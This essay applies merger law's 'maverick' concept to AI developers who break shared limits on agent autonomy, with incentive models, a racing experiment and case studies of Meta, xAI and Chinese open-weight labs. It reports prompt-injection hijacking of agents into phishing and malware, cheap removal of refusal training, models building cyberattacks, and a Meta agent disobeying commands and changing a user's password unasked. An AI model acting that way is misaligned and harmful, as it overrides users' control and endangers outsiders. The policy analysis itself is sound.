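T-Mobile's later record doesn't settle the matter. Truth on the Market notes that T-Mobile's market share had reached 17 per cent by the end of 2016, but that about half the increase came from its merger with another network, MetroPCS. AT&T's share stayed at 32 per cent and Verizon's rose from 33 to 35, which the blog takes as a sign that T-Mobile never threatened either of them. However, incumbents can keep their customers by cutting prices in response to a maverick, so one would expect steady shares whether T-Mobile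 had no effect or had forced the larger networks to offer better terms. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what AT&T and Verizon charged and why they changed their prices.

T-Mobile's proposed merger with Sprint, another small network, raised the question of whether an antitrust authority could replace a maverick. Gene Kimmelman of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, argued that Sprint could also be seen as a maverick, and that a combined company the size of AT&T would have AT&T's incentives. The Justice Department approved the merger on the condition that most of the divested assets go to Dish, a satellite television company. In *New York v. Deutsche Telekom* (2020), a federal court allowed the merger and accepted that Dish would compete as a disruptive maverick with low prices.

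Kwoka and colleagues criticise this reasoning because nobody explained how Dish would come to behave like a maverick. On Baker's account the criticism is fair, because assets may give a firm the ability to disrupt a market, but whether it wants to depends on its costs, its size and what it would earn by cooperating. The European Commission was somewhat more careful in a similar case in 2006, when T-Mobile bought the Austrian network tele.ring. It required measures to strengthen a smaller rival, Hutchison 3G, and argued that Hutchison's incentives and customers were similar to tele.ring's.

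Authorities raise the maverick argument more often than they establish it. Between 1993 and 2003, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a maverick was involved in almost a fifth of the mergers it challenged over coordination, usually to support another concern. Bromfield and Olczak examined 274 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2013 on mergers that raised competition concerns. The European Commission considered whether there was a maverick in 22 of them and established that there was in 5. Those firms were small, with an average market share of about 9 per cent, and the usual evidence was that they had recently been gaining customers. In the merger of the gas suppliers Linde and BOC, the European Commission recognised two aggressive competitors but doubted that one of them could expand, and treated only Linde as a maverick.

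### Whether the label is worth keeping

Critics have objected that nobody has defined a maverick well enough for a court to recognise one. The 2010 definition would cover almost any successful competitor, since competitors are supposed to disrupt the market to the benefit of customers. The 2023 definition is broader still. Judge Howell found that all three tax software companies had forced their rivals to improve, which illustrates the problem.

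Truth on the Market goes further and calls the maverick a myth. The blog argues that every formal model assumes some firm is different, and that if the difference is lower costs, the theory is about costs and the word "maverick" adds nothing. Its *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020) argues that identical firms would all be equally tempted to undercut, so a model that singles out one firm as a maverick has assumed its conclusion. The blog also argues that T-Mobile was merely selling a worse service at a lower price in 2011, when it trailed its rivals in introducing 4G.

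The blog makes the same complaint about a laboratory experiment by Darai, Roux and Schneider (2020), in which participants played firms that could set prices and offer to buy one another. Participants made more offers when the market price was close to cost, which suggests that firms turn to mergers when tacit collusion has failed. In the experiment, mavericks were also more reluctant to accept an offer. According to the blog, the researchers defined a maverick partly by its refusal of such offers, which would make that finding circular. The objection does not affect the result about when firms make offers.

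Kwoka and colleagues reply with their model of an entrant that turns cooperative as it grows. They still assume a cost advantage, but they derive the point at which they predict the firm will stop being disruptive. That point also depends on the number of incumbents. If the example entrant faces two competing incumbents, it turns cooperative at a capacity of 8 per cent instead of 20, because their rivalry has already lowered the price it can charge. Southwest Airlines' route figures are broadly consistent with the model. Fares were 21 per cent lower on routes where Southwest had less than a quarter of the passengers, and a further 8.9 per cent lower where it had between a quarter and a half. The extra reduction was 7.4 per cent between half and three-quarters, and there was none above three-quarters.

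The complaint about T-Mobile's service raises a factual question. How much a worse product at a lower price restrains a better one depends on how many customers would switch to it. The critics are right that calling T-Mobile a maverick does not show how many would have switched.

The label "maverick" is best treated as a conclusion that carries no weight as evidence. An investigator has to show that the firm gains more than its rivals do by refusing to coordinate, that it can grow, and that its rivals respond to it. Calling the firm a maverick adds nothing to that proof and can't substitute for it.

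### A checklist for AI

The table applies these tests to a developer suspected of breaking a shared limit on AI autonomy. The last column shows how far each test carries over from merger law.

| Question | Evidence in a merger case | Evidence in an AI case | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there coordination to disrupt? | Past or attempted coordination; terms that rivals can see | A common limit still in force, with evidence of agreement or mutual response | Yes, though a shared precaution can look the same |
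| Did the firm depart first, or refuse to follow? | Price cuts and refused increases | Approval steps removed, longer unattended runs, earlier releases | Partly; there is no price series |
| Does a shock to the firm move the others? | Rivals' prices after its costs or capacity change | Rivals' settings and release dates after it gains or loses funds, staff or computing power | In principle, but suitable events are few |
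| Could it grow enough to matter? | Spare capacity; a rising market share | Computing power; rivals' customers who would switch | Yes, except that market share misses free and open-weight models |
| Would the others hold back without it? | Whether other firms are equally disruptive | Whether another developer would release a similar agent | Yes |
| Will its incentive last? | Cost advantage, size and ownership | The same, plus how much of any harm it would bear | Yes, with that addition |
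| What do internal documents show? | Plans and messages written in the ordinary course of business | Product plans and discussions of a rival's agent | Yes, for an authority that can obtain them |
| Does its conduct help customers? | Lower prices or better products | Time saved for users, set against harm to outsiders | No; a benefit to customers does not settle the matter |

The lack of price data is the biggest practical gap. Airline fares use the same unit on every route, so an economist can estimate how much one carrier lowers them, but limits on autonomy have no common unit. An investigator can build a rough substitute by recording, at regular intervals, which actions each agent needs permission for by default, how long it may run unattended, and how long after completion each model is released. The index that Staufer and colleagues compiled records such information for the end of 2025,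 but data from one date cannot show which developer changed its limits first. Developers also change these settings when their models become more reliable, so one developer's change soon after another's is weaker evidence of a response than successive price cuts would be.

Market shares are misleading for a different reason. They normally measure sales or capacity, and a model that people download free and run on their own machines has neither in the usual sense. Download counts are a poor substitute, because many people who download a model never put it to serious use. A better measure is how many of the restrained developers' customers could use the free model for the same work, which is close to the test of quality in the 1992 footnote.

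Retaliation also works differently for limits on autonomy than for prices. When sellers punish a price cutter by lowering their own prices, they lose money for a while and can raise prices again later. Developers could respond to a less restrained agent by loosening the limits on their own agents, but they would then take on the risk of accidents they had been trying to avoid. If they fear those accidents, their threat to retaliate is not very credible. An incumbent's failure to respond is therefore weak evidence that the entrant posed no competitive threat, since the incumbent may have lost customers and decided that keeping its limits was worth the loss.

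## Calculating an actor's incentive to break the restraint

A test of incentives for AI autonomy has to include the harm to outsiders that merger law leaves out, or at least the part of it that the actor would have to pay for. A simple version compares what an actor would gain by breaking the restraint with what it would expect to lose. The actor breaks the restraint when

**G > p × min(H, A) + S**

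- **G** is the actor's private gain from breaking the restraint instead of keeping it. For a company this is mostly profit.
- **p** is the probability that breaking the restraint causes serious harm. Only the added probability counts, so if the same accident would have happened anyway, p is zero.
- **H** is the size of the harm in money, whoever suffers it.
- **A** is the value of the assets a court could reach. The expression min(H, A) means the smaller of H and A, since a court can't collect more than the harm or more than the actor owns.
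- **S** is the expected cost of sanctions and lost business, such as fines and departing customers, after allowing for how likely each is.

The test assumes that the actor cares only about average outcomes and that the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes. If victims often can't prove who harmed them, the actor can expect to pay less and has a stronger incentive to go ahead.

### A worked example

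All the figures in this example are invented. Three actors could each release an agent that works without human approval. The release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500bn of harm, and there are no sanctions or lost customers, so S is zero.

| Actor | Gain (G) | Assets (A) | Expected payment | Decision | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $2bn | $300bn | $3bn | Holds back | $5bn |
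| Start-up | $100m | $200m | $2m | Goes ahead | $5bn |
| Hobbyist | $50,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | Goes ahead | $5bn |

The agent and the expected harm of $5bn are the same in every row. The incumbent holds back because it would expect to pay $3bn to gain $2bn. The start-up and the hobbyist go ahead for much smaller gains because they have so little to lose. But the incumbent doesn't bear the full harm either, so it would also go ahead if its gain were $4bn, even though the expected harm would be greater.

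Going ahead leaves the start-up $98m better off on average, so sanctions would deter it only if their expected cost were above $98m. If regulators caught half of all violators, the fine would have to be more than $196m, which is nearly everything the start-up owns. If they caught fewer than 49 per cent, no fine the start-up could pay would be large enough. A fine that applied only after an accident would have to exceed $9.8bn, because the start-up would have only a 1 per cent chance of paying it. Sanctions on an actor with few assets therefore work best if they apply to the release itself, before any accident, or if they are not financial.

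### Why limited assets weaken liability

The limit on A comes from the economics of accidents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses "judgment-proof" people and firms, meaning those that cannot fully pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and an electricity company with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

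In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral actor goes ahead when its benefit exceeds the cost of its precautions plus the probability of an accident multiplied by its assets. The socially optimal decision would count the whole loss instead of only the actor's assets. The test above makes the same comparison as the actor's, except that G is the gain after paying for precautions and S also includes the other penalties.

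Limited assets also affect how much care an actor takes. Suppose a $10m safety evaluation would halve the chance of disaster in the worked example, saving society $2.5bn in expected harm. It would save the incumbent $1.5bn in expected payments but the start-up only $1m, so the start-up would release the agent without it. The incumbent would pay for the evaluation. Its expected payment would then be $1.5bn, less than its gain, so it might release the agent too, even though the expected harm would still be $2.5bn.

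An actor's incentive depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can make an actor with few assets more careful, because an actor that takes proper care owes nothing. If the evaluation cost $1.5m, the start-up would skip it under strict liability, because it would save only $1m. Under a negligence rule the start-up would buy the evaluation, provided that courts accepted it as proper care, because it would then avoid the whole $2m. However, a careful actor doesn't pay for the remaining harm under a negligence rule, so it may go ahead when it shouldn't.

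Insurance could make the start-up consider more of the harm, but the start-up has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to pay himself. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, their customers may take even less care than before, since they no longer risk their own assets.

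A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep out people they shouldn't. For instance, the owner of a chemical plant may be willing and able to pay for the $100,000 of harm the plant causes on average, but not have the $2m that a serious accident would cost. In the 1986 article he also considers making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and threatening prison. Making parent companies liable increases the assets a court can reach, provided that the parent can control what the smaller firm does. Prison works even on someone with no assets, though it is costly to society. He considers each remedy imperfect and expects a combination to work best.

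Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) which AI developers could not pay a $20bn judgment, a sum he takes as about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought inability to pay was extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but plausible for start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic had few assets that a court could sell, though they might have been able to raise the money from investors. Start-ups' finances change quickly, so an investigator using this method would need current figures. Even a company with net assets in the hundreds of billions could be unable to pay for a larger harm, such as the $500bn one in the worked example.

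### How a race changes the gain

So far G has been a fixed sum, but in a race it depends on what the other developers do. A developer that holds back gives up the profit from its own release and may also lose the market to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by neglecting safety.

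Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team was less likely to win anyway and so risks less by being careless.

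Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a leading team will cut safety to stay in front if it knows a rival is close behind. Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams neglect safety in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

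The finding about knowledge concerns how capable each team is, not whether it is keeping a restraint, so it doesn't conflict with the need for outsiders to verify one. Teams in the model choose their level of safety once, without watching whether the others keep a promise. An evaluator could confirm that a developer is keeping its limit without revealing how close the developer is to its next AI system. Under the model, that would be safer than publishing both facts.

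*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

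For that reason, p in the test must be the added probability of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that other developers already create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and one more would raise it to 10.5 per cent. Only the extra half a percentage point counts against joining. A firm can therefore believe that the race is very dangerous and still find that breaking the restraint itself adds little risk.

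Under the same model, restraint can also be in a firm's interest, provided that others can check its promises. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that people calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when real money is at stake. They recruited 471 people online and paired them at random as rival companies in a technology race. 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. About 44 per cent of the participants were South African and 11 per cent Polish.

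In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, worth two pence. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie.

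Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Each player could see the other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
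|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a 90 per cent maximum risk than at 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles each person chose, would affect their choices, but it had no significant effect. The researchers added a group with a 10 per cent maximum risk after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two, so players did not ignore the risk altogether.

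In the researchers' main analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80 per cent. The effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. The response is understandable given the payoffs, because someone who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4 units, less than they would get by matching the opponent, even at the highest risk.

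The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the version of the analysis that accounted for a player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the version that didn't. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead no longer made them more cautious. In a simpler version that didn't let the effect of a lead depend on previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

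Fernández Domingos and Han say that these patterns do not prove cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. The harm in the game also fell only on the winner, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when most of the harm would fall on others, as it would for the start-up in the worked example.

Subject to those limits, the experiment suggests that a developer's position and its rivals' latest moves may matter as well as its risk tolerance. Looking only for reckless founders could miss a cautious developer that becomes the one most likely to break a restraint after a rival overtakes it or removes an approval step. G and p therefore need recalculating after each such event.

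### What the test leaves out

The test counts what a court could take from an actor, but bankruptcy would also destroy the actor's future profits. Suppose the start-up in the worked example expects future profits worth $10bn today and would lose them all in a disaster. A 1 per cent chance of disaster then adds an expected loss of $100m. Together with the $2m in damages, that is enough to make the start-up hold back. An investigator can include the lost profits in S. A start-up with a high valuation may therefore be more cautious than its bank balance suggests, while a failing one has few future profits to lose.

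Trout gives this as one reason to doubt that limited assets are the main problem among leading AI developers. He had previously taken the opposite view. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommended compulsory insurance like that for nuclear power, partly because developers might be unable to pay. A year later, he thought Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash in case of an accident, because they also care about winning the race and about things other than money. His argument rests on intuition, and he accepts that limited assets matter for smaller developers.

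**Reputation** can deter an actor if its customers would leave after an accident, and the loss of their business also belongs in S. However, a serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, much as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The developer responsible would bear only part of that damage.

**Staff** can punish a developer by leaving. More than 700 OpenAI employees showed this power in November 2023 when they threatened to quit after the board removed Altman, but they used it to bring back a chief executive, not to enforce a safety limit. Employees may just as easily prefer to work for whichever developer is moving fastest. Staff also complicate the estimate of A, because much of a start-up's value lies in what its employees know, and a court can't sell that to compensate victims. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor,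 so this value can leave with them just when victims sue.

**Insurance** shifts some of the cost of harm from the actor to its insurer. An insured actor's expected cost is its premium plus whatever harm the policy doesn't cover, up to the limit of its own assets. If the premium doesn't depend on how the actor behaves, the insured part of the harm no longer deters it. Trout considers $20bn the limit of commercial cover, and that would pay for only 4 per cent of a $500bn disaster.

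Finally, developers may **sincerely disagree about p**. How much this matters depends on the actor's wealth. In the worked example, the incumbent holds back if it believes p is above about 0.67 per cent, so two people who put the risk at 0.5 per cent and 1.5 per cent would make opposite predictions about what it will do. They would make the same prediction about the start-up and the hobbyist, who would go ahead at any probability below 50 per cent.

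To predict what an actor will do, an investigator should use the actor's own estimate of p, even if it is wrong. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups, and the more independent actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them badly underestimates the risk. To judge whether the actor ought to hold back, the investigator should use the best outside estimate, because the harm to society depends on the true probability. For an incumbent, internal risk assessments are important evidence, because better information about p might change its decision. For a start-up like the one in the example, an investigator will learn more from its accounts, its ownership and the penalties it faces.

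## Assessing trailing laboratories, open-weight developers and start-ups

Three kinds of company have a reason to give AI agents more autonomy than the leading developers do. A laboratory that trails the leaders wants to win their customers, a developer that publishes its model's weights wants people to build on the model, and a start-up needs a product that larger companies don't yet sell. Whether any of them is a maverick also depends on its conduct and its influence in the market.

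### Meta and xAI

The best-documented case is Muse, a Meta agent that operates apps and software for its user. According to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, Meta had a releasable version by about April 2026 but spent months more on safety features. In tests with employees, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. This was restraint because Meta chose to delay the release.

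In August an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, became popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said his senior colleagues knew that Muse had recently changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Instinct prompted the release and pointed to the months of delay. The two accounts differ only about why Meta stopped holding Muse back.

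Muse had already been available for a week when Zuckerberg cited its delay on 15 September to argue that each developer could set its own safe pace. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he also argued that developers would face serious legal and financial consequences for harm, and that users would reject agents that didn't act as they intended. In the incentive test, these correspond to the limit on what a court can collect and the cost of lost business. Both apply to Meta, which is worth more than $1.5 trillion, but users have little reason to leave an agent that harms only strangers.

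Meta also had much to gain. It had trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in chatbots and coding tools, and Muse gave it an early lead in personal agents, with more than 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing Muse early had a 1 per cent chance of causing $10bn of harm. Even if Meta had to pay for all of that harm, its expected cost would be $100m, which may be small compared with the value of leading a new market. A company can therefore abandon a restraint even when it would have to pay for nearly all the harm it causes.

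On this evidence, Meta still does not meet the test for a maverick. It dropped a limit it had set for itself, and nothing shows that other developers were collectively holding back personal agents. OpenAI announced an agent called Dots three weeks after Muse's release, but that is probably too little time to have built it in response.

xAI has more of a maverick's reputation. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a model, and added one the following month. That departed from an industry norm about disclosure, not from a limit on autonomy. Nor did xAI break a promise to slow down, since it had made none.

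Neither xAI nor Meta trailed by much. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released three months earlier, and below GPT-5 (150), released a month later. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 and then used in its agent, scored 155.1, against 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Both companies were close enough for customers to switch to them, so either could become a maverick if it dropped a limit the others kept. To show that xAI had done so, an investigator would need to know its agents' default permissions before and after its rivals set theirs.

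### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private machines that the developer can't monitor. Releasing a safer version later doesn't remove the earlier copies.

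A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training remains in the weights when they are released. However, anyone who has the weights can alter them, and the refusals are often easy to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. A pause for human approval is an even weaker safeguard because it is usually part of the agent framework, which isn't included in the weights.

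Publishing a model's weights also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful. If the model causes harm, someone else will have been running it, often after modifying it, so victims may never learn who developed it or may be unable to blame the developer. Sanctions may not restore that incentive. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly exclude open models.

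### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models can take customers from closed ones only if they are good enough for the same work. Evaluators usually express the difference in capability as a lag, meaning the time since closed models reached the same level.

| Evaluator and date | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
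| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

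UK AISI's overall lag estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber skills, and the institute warns against applying it to anything else. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with closed models only about two months older. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek couldn't have seen and found a gap of eight months. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* likewise estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade the models' performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

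The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly constant. This criticism applies more to CAISI's claim that the gap is widening than to the size of the gap in May. CAISI also committed to its tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range for the lag, but an investigator should use the figure for the skill in dispute.

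### The government tests of Chinese models as agents

An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails, documents or web pages it reads, instead of its user's instructions. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely to follow such planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

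By the following summer, at least one Chinese developer had improved on this. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the American ones. But GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten tasks that required it to build a working cyberattack by itself.

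Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the leading American agents but still trailed them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best two closed models managed six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

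The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. A would-be attacker is therefore choosing between an open-weight model that doesn't refuse and a stronger closed model that may block the request, and for that attacker the open-weight model may not lag at all.

### Six open-weight developers

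**Z.ai** is the strongest candidate because it departed from an identifiable practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. In August 2026 Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so capable at this that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The delay was a real precaution, but it was temporary, whereas its rivals' registration requirement has no end date.

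Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The model did this for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Z.ai's finances show why a developer's exposure is hard to estimate. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105m and its July 2026 market value at $65bn. A court couldn't seize that market value, but shareholders would lose it if a disaster destroyed the company. A 1 per cent chance of such a disaster means an expected loss of $650m, about six times the year's revenue. If there were only a one in ten chance of anyone tracing the disaster to Z.ai, the expected loss would fall to $65m. Z.ai therefore has a lot to lose, but publishing its weights reduces its share of the risk by making a disaster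 harder to trace.

**Moonshot** planned from the start to release Kimi K3's weights within about 11 days of the model's launch on 16 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of the launch, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. Epoch AI lists the earlier Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says the K3 licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. In tightening its terms, Moonshot resembles the maverick described by Kwoka and colleagues, which becomes less disruptive as it grows. However, the new terms affect who profits from the model and do not limit how autonomously it runs.

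**DeepSeek**, whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025, is mainly a low-cost producer. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4 Pro did not get as far as the others, so it puts more pressure on prices than on limits to autonomy. DeepSeek's models can still do harm. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

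There is less evidence about the other three. **Alibaba** sells cloud computing, so it can profit when people run its free Qwen models on its machines. But Epoch AI lists some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through Alibaba's own service, so the company can still withdraw them. **Xiaomi** sells phones and cars, and a free model could make both more attractive. Both companies have large businesses to lose. **Mistral**, in France, is closer to the start-up in the worked example, since Trout thought it might be unable to pay a $20bn judgment. Limited assets don't make a company disruptive, though, and there is no evidence that Mistral has changed how its rivals behave.

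Z.ai and Moonshot matter because their models now compete for the work that earns closed developers money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the AI industry newsletter SemiAnalysis judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rise to more than $65bn in annual revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. The committee has a political interest in making the threat look large, but The Decoder independently reports that the coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one. OpenAI's Greg Brockman publicly warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

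### Start-ups that sell agents

Instinct gained more from moving early than most companies could. It later raised $1bn at a valuation of $10bn, and its 23-year-old founder, Noah Shinn, said on a podcast that the outcome of the race was worth "trillions of dollars". Before that round, it probably had few assets for a court to take. Afterwards, a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole company would cost its owners an expected $100m, so success should have made it more careful. If The Indian Express's sources are right, Instinct also influenced a company with vastly more money and computing power. But there is no evidence that Instinct's agent had fewer limits than its rivals' agents, and it may have been popular simply because it was good.

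Buyers and investigators can rarely fill such gaps from public documents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 agents (12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows). For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. The researchers classed 13 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

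A start-up that publishes no results may still have tested its agent thoroughly, and a small company has fewer people to write reports. Most of the 30 agents lacked published results, so missing results don't show that a developer is a maverick, whether the agent is Perplexity's Comet or any of the others.

### Whether a follower can break a restraint at the frontier

If the leaders agree not to build anything more capable than their present models, most of these companies can't break that restraint at first, because they are months behind and can't build such a model either. They could break it only if the restraint lasts longer than their lag.

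Anthropic's 14-day bar on using a new model in research and a six-week delay to training both end long before a developer four months behind could reach the same level. Even if the leader made no progress for those six weeks while its followers continued at their usual speed, its lead would shrink only from 17 weeks to 11.

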